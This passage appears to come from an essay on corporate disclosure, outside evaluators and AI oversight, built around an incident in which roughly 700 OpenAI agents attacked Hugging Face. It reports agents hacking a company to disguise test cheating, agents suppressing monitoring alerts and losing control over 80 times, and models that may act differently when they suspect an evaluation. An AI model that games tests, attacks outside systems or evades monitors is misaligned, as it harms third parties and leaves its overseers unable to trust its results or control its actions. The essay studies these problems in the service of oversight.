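Outsiders had to correct the second point in OpenAI's first statement, about the agents' motive. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents already had a way to produce the test's answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. According to the Washington Examiner's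 *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had previously thought that one or two agents were responsible.

The investigators were frank about the limits of their work. OpenAI had agreed to an investigation limited to seven questions and a range of dates, and could redact any non-public information. The investigation did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

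Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omitted the instructions its researchers had given the agents and was less technical than Hugging Face's.

State officials had lost patience with OpenAI before either August report appeared. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states. According to the Iowa Attorney General, the coalition complained of OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products". Inability would be a competence violation, while unwillingness is much closer to an integrity violation. On August 24, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena.

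In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that the company's safety assurances were misleading, and that it obstructed the state's investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson told Boone (2026) that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company's response had been extensive and transparent.

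We can't tell from these reactions how admitting the failure affected public trust in OpenAI. We would need to know how people would have reacted if OpenAI had kept quiet, and what would have happened if someone else had then traced the attack to the company.

### Whether admitting a failure costs trust

Psychologists use the term "stealing thunder" for revealing bad news about yourself before somebody else does. Much of the early work concerned trials. In *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (1993), Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle gave mock jurors a case that included a damaging fact. The fact did less harm when the side it hurt brought it up first than when the opposing side did.

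Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found something similar for companies in *Stealing Thunder* (2005). People judged a company more credible if it announced its own crisis than if they heard about it from someone else.

The advantage of announcing one's own bad news depends partly on people not seeing the announcement as a tactic. In *Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited* (2003), Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Kipling Williams found that the benefit disappeared when the opposing lawyer told mock jurors about the tactic. California did something similar when it called OpenAI's public statements self-serving.

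OpenAI only half stole the thunder. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, but OpenAI was the first to say who was behind it.

Kathleen Mazor, Steven Simon and colleagues studied disclosure in medicine, among people with more at stake than mock jurors. For *Health Plan Members' Views about Disclosure of Medical Errors* (2004), they sent descriptions of medical errors to members of an American health plan, and 958 replied. The doctor fully admitted the mistake and took responsibility in some versions but not in others. Full disclosure made people more trusting and less inclined to change doctors, but it reduced their interest in seeing a lawyer only in some circumstances. The errors were imagined, though, and readers knew that something had gone wrong even when the doctor didn't say so, whereas a real patient may never find out.

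The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation where the hospital was at fault. Allen Kachalia, Samuel Kaufman and colleagues studied the results in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010). New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The study had no comparison hospitals, so other changes in Michigan could explain part of the fall, and the compensation may have mattered as much as the disclosure. Still, the hospitals did not see the surge in claims that their lawyers had good reason to fear.

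Disclosure looks much worse in *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), where Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report the 13 experiments on admitting AI use mentioned earlier. Students, for example, had less trust in a professor who disclosed using AI to grade their work. Trust fell however people worded the disclosure, and whether it was voluntary or compulsory. But it fell further when someone else exposed their use of AI than when they admitted it themselves.

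That last result reconciles the three lines of research, which seem to disagree because they compare disclosure with different things. Against exposure by somebody else, disclosure does well in the courtroom, in companies and in Schilke and Reimann's experiments. Against a silence that nobody ever breaks, it does badly. (Using AI is also not a failure in itself, so the size of the penalty may not carry over to a company whose agents have attacked someone.)

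### Why a company may still keep quiet

Suppose that a company loses 10 points of public trust if it admits an incident and 25 if it is caught hiding it. If the company cares only about trust, it should disclose the incident when the chance of being caught is above 10 in 25, or 40%. With a 20% chance of being caught, hiding the incident loses 5 points on average, so staying silent looks better, but with a 60% chance the average loss rises to 15 points, more than the 10 lost by disclosing.

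In practice, the choice is probably more lopsided, because admitting an incident hurts a company immediately, while exposure may take years. An executive who expects to leave before then has little reason to consider it. The benefits of openness also come slowly, because a company builds a record of candour over many incidents, and one that hides the first few never starts. The public then cannot tell whether a company that reports few incidents has had few or is hiding them.

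Comparing incident counts can make the company that discloses more look less safe. Suppose two companies each lose control of their agents 100 times. One monitors them closely, finds 80 cases and publishes all of them. The other finds 20 and publishes 10. A reader who compares the totals may think the second company is eight times safer, though it is no safer and knows far less about its own agents.

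The lawsuit against OpenAI uses the company's own disclosures against it. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of agents over 80 times during testing. According to Boone, the lawsuit also draws on OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A prosecutor can hardly ignore such admissions, and people whom the agents could harm deserve a remedy. But a lawyer at a rival company may well conclude that the company should keep fewer written records.

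Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, while drafting their report and negotiating redactions, they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They stand by their conclusions. Their admission was candid, but readers now know that fear of losing access had some influence on how the investigators wrote.

Inspections and whistleblowers encourage disclosure by making silence riskier. Reducing the penalty for admitting problems can also help. In the United States, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. For AI, The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. This would help make incident counts comparable. If every company had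 to look equally hard, a long list would not by itself suggest unusual honesty or unusual danger, and readers would have to examine the incidents to judge.

Some readers think better of a company that discloses its mistakes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that his opinion of Anthropic improved moderately after it disclosed a series of mistakes it could have kept to itself. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, and hadn't expected to hear about all of them. But his better opinion depended on the company not silently leaving out the worst ones. Readers can't check that on their own, which is the main reason to want outside evaluators.

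### What makes an overseer believable

An evaluator can fail the public because it wants to please the company, sees too little, or publishes conclusions that nobody else can check. The company may also stop it from publishing what it sees. Strength in one area does little to make up for weakness in another, since even an honest evaluator can't report a problem in records it never received.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and too many friends at the companies it assesses, and because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will. METR itself has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared building that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to step aside from an audit.

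METR's conduct is some evidence the other way. It took no payment from OpenAI for the August investigation, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by its own estimate. It has also publicly challenged Anthropic, which argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* replied that the company had not adequately supported that conclusion. People have a reason to take an evaluator's approval seriously if it sometimes objects. This doesn't answer Gyges's point about access, because a company that tolerates one critical review could still end the evaluator's access after a worse one.

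Access can also reveal things that a careful outsider would never find. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain there, giving a central estimate just under two and admitting that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was not false, but it was more reassuring than the private one. Brinsa objects that the public got METR's verdict without most of the evidence behind it, so readers had to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

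### Two sets of terms

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The two companies have carried out those promises differently.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may then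 say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16. It covers four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each with its own limited task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six of the company's staff will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

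| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff; others with less access | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Limited to an agreed task |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's commitment | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
| Company's power over publication | No veto; redactions in set categories | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
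| Evaluators' right to comment on limits | METR can say whether redactions were justified | Apollo Research can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but thought the four groups were credible and their projects valuable, and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do any of this.

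Anthropic's terms are better for finding unexpected problems. An evaluator with a fixed task can miss a related problem, much as the August investigators had no mandate to judge OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI's arrangement has the advantage of involving four organisations, which are harder to win over than one and may notice what another has overlooked. Both companies still decide who gets access and can decline to renew the arrangement.

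Evaluators' right to describe the limits of an assessment may matter more than it seems. If they are free to report what they weren't allowed to see, the absence of any reported restrictions suggests there were none, and readers can better judge how much to discount a report. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. When a second evaluator can repeat a test, the public doesn't have to take the first evaluator's results on trust.

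### Dismissals and deadlines

Outside evaluators learn a lot from employees. Wijk and colleagues spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and described many of them as forthcoming. Employees who fear for their jobs will be less forthcoming, even if the formal terms stay the same.

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press published both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was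 how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules said. A company can have a sound reason to punish a leak, but it can also use a confidentiality rule to get rid of critics. In either case, if other employees can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, some will avoid all of them. Clear written rules about what staff may tell evaluators would reduce that fear.

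On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has published the standards those auditors might apply. The commitments are also voluntary. METR's critics ask who pays it, what it can see, and whether it can publish a finding its client dislikes, and the same questions apply to each of these auditors.

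### When a model suspects a test

Some doubt about evaluators' results is justified. The best current example comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Researchers call this suspicion evaluation awareness.

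A driver who spots a police car slows down, so her speed at that moment is weak evidence of how she usually drives. If she speeds past the police car anyway, that is much stronger evidence. Evaluation awareness, an AI model's recognition that it is being tested, similarly weakens good test results as evidence more than bad ones.

Suppose one model in five is dangerous, and that dangerous models misbehave in 50% of tests and safe ones in 1% when they don't suspect they are being tested. When they do suspect it, both rates fall by nine-tenths, to 5% and 0.1%.

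| What the evaluator sees | Chance the model is dangerous if it suspects nothing | Chance if it suspects a test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 20% |
| The model behaves well | 11% | 19% |
| The model misbehaves | 93% | 93% |

When a model shows no misbehavior in a test, the evaluator's concern falls by nearly half if the model didn't suspect it was being tested, but barely changes if it did. Misbehavior is equally alarming in both cases, because safe and unsafe models alike misbehave less when they suspect a test.

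The example assumes that suspicion affects safe and dangerous models in the same proportion, which might not be true. A model could misbehave because it thinks the test is only a game and nobody will get hurt, in which case a bad result would also be less alarming. The Hugging Face incident is a reason not to discount bad results on those grounds, since those agents knew they had been given a test and still attacked a real company.

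The 96% figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, not how often it concluded that it was. Even that conclusion wouldn't show that the model behaved differently as a result. If the model raised the possibility just as often in ordinary use, its suspicion wouldn't distinguish tests from real work, and its good behaviour in tests might carry over. Evaluators could learn more by comparing the two settings.

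This is a reason to give less weight to a clean result on a test that the model could recognise, but not to dismiss evaluators in general. Someone who dismissed them all would have to throw out the 96% figure as well. Evaluators also have other kinds of evidence. The August investigators studied records of what agents had actually done. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the reasons why testing a finished model is not enough, and argues for watching models during training and while a developer uses them internally. Calibrated suspicion here means asking how an evaluator reached a reassuring result, whereas indiscriminate distrust means treating passed and failed tests as equally worthless.

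### Proving that an official is genuine

An overseer's terms and record, however good, lose much of their value if anyone can impersonate it. In early 2025, fraudsters posing as Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, phoned some of the country's richest business people and asked for money to free kidnapped journalists. At least one of them, Massimo Moratti, the former owner of Inter Milan football club, sent nearly €1 million. That summer, the *Washington Post* reported on a State Department cable about someone who had used AI to imitate the voice and writing of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The impostor had contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress.

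These targets were experienced people with staff to advise them, and some knew the official personally. Familiarity can even help the fraudster, because a recognised voice seems to need no further proof. Secrecy and urgency also help. A minister supposedly arranging a ransom has a good reason to ask the target not to check with anyone else.

The simplest thing a genuine official can do is invite the listener to hang up and call back on a number he finds himself, much as Halifax customers can dial 159. Sounding more genuine won't solve the problem, and neither will reciting personal details that a fraudster could have bought. The listener can also make it a rule to distrust anyone who objects to being checked.

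The British bank Monzo has made it quicker to check whether a call is genuine, because a customer can open the bank's app and see whether Monzo is on the line. The method works because the customer already has the app and doesn't rely on anything the caller says. Regulators could do something similar by giving every warning they send a reference number that the recipient can look up on the regulator's website. Recipients would have to type in the address themselves, since fraudsters have already copied the FBI's complaints site.

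Authenticating the phone number offers weaker protection. American phone companies now digitally sign many calls to show that the caller has the right to use the number displayed, but a fraudster can rent a number legitimately and still lie about who he is. Digital signatures on emails and documents are stronger, for much the same reasons as signed photographs, though few people know how to check them.

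Published reports are easier to verify than phone calls. METR put its August findings on its own website, and OpenAI linked to them from its announcement, so a forger would have had to tamper with both sites. A private warning to a hospital or bank about a dangerous model has no second source unless the evaluator arranges one beforehand, for example by agreeing on a contact and a way to call back.

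All these methods prove only who sent a warning. That is enough for a bank's customer, who already has reasons to trust the bank. A hospital manager who has never heard of METR would learn very little from proof that METR sent a message, and would still need to see METR's track record.
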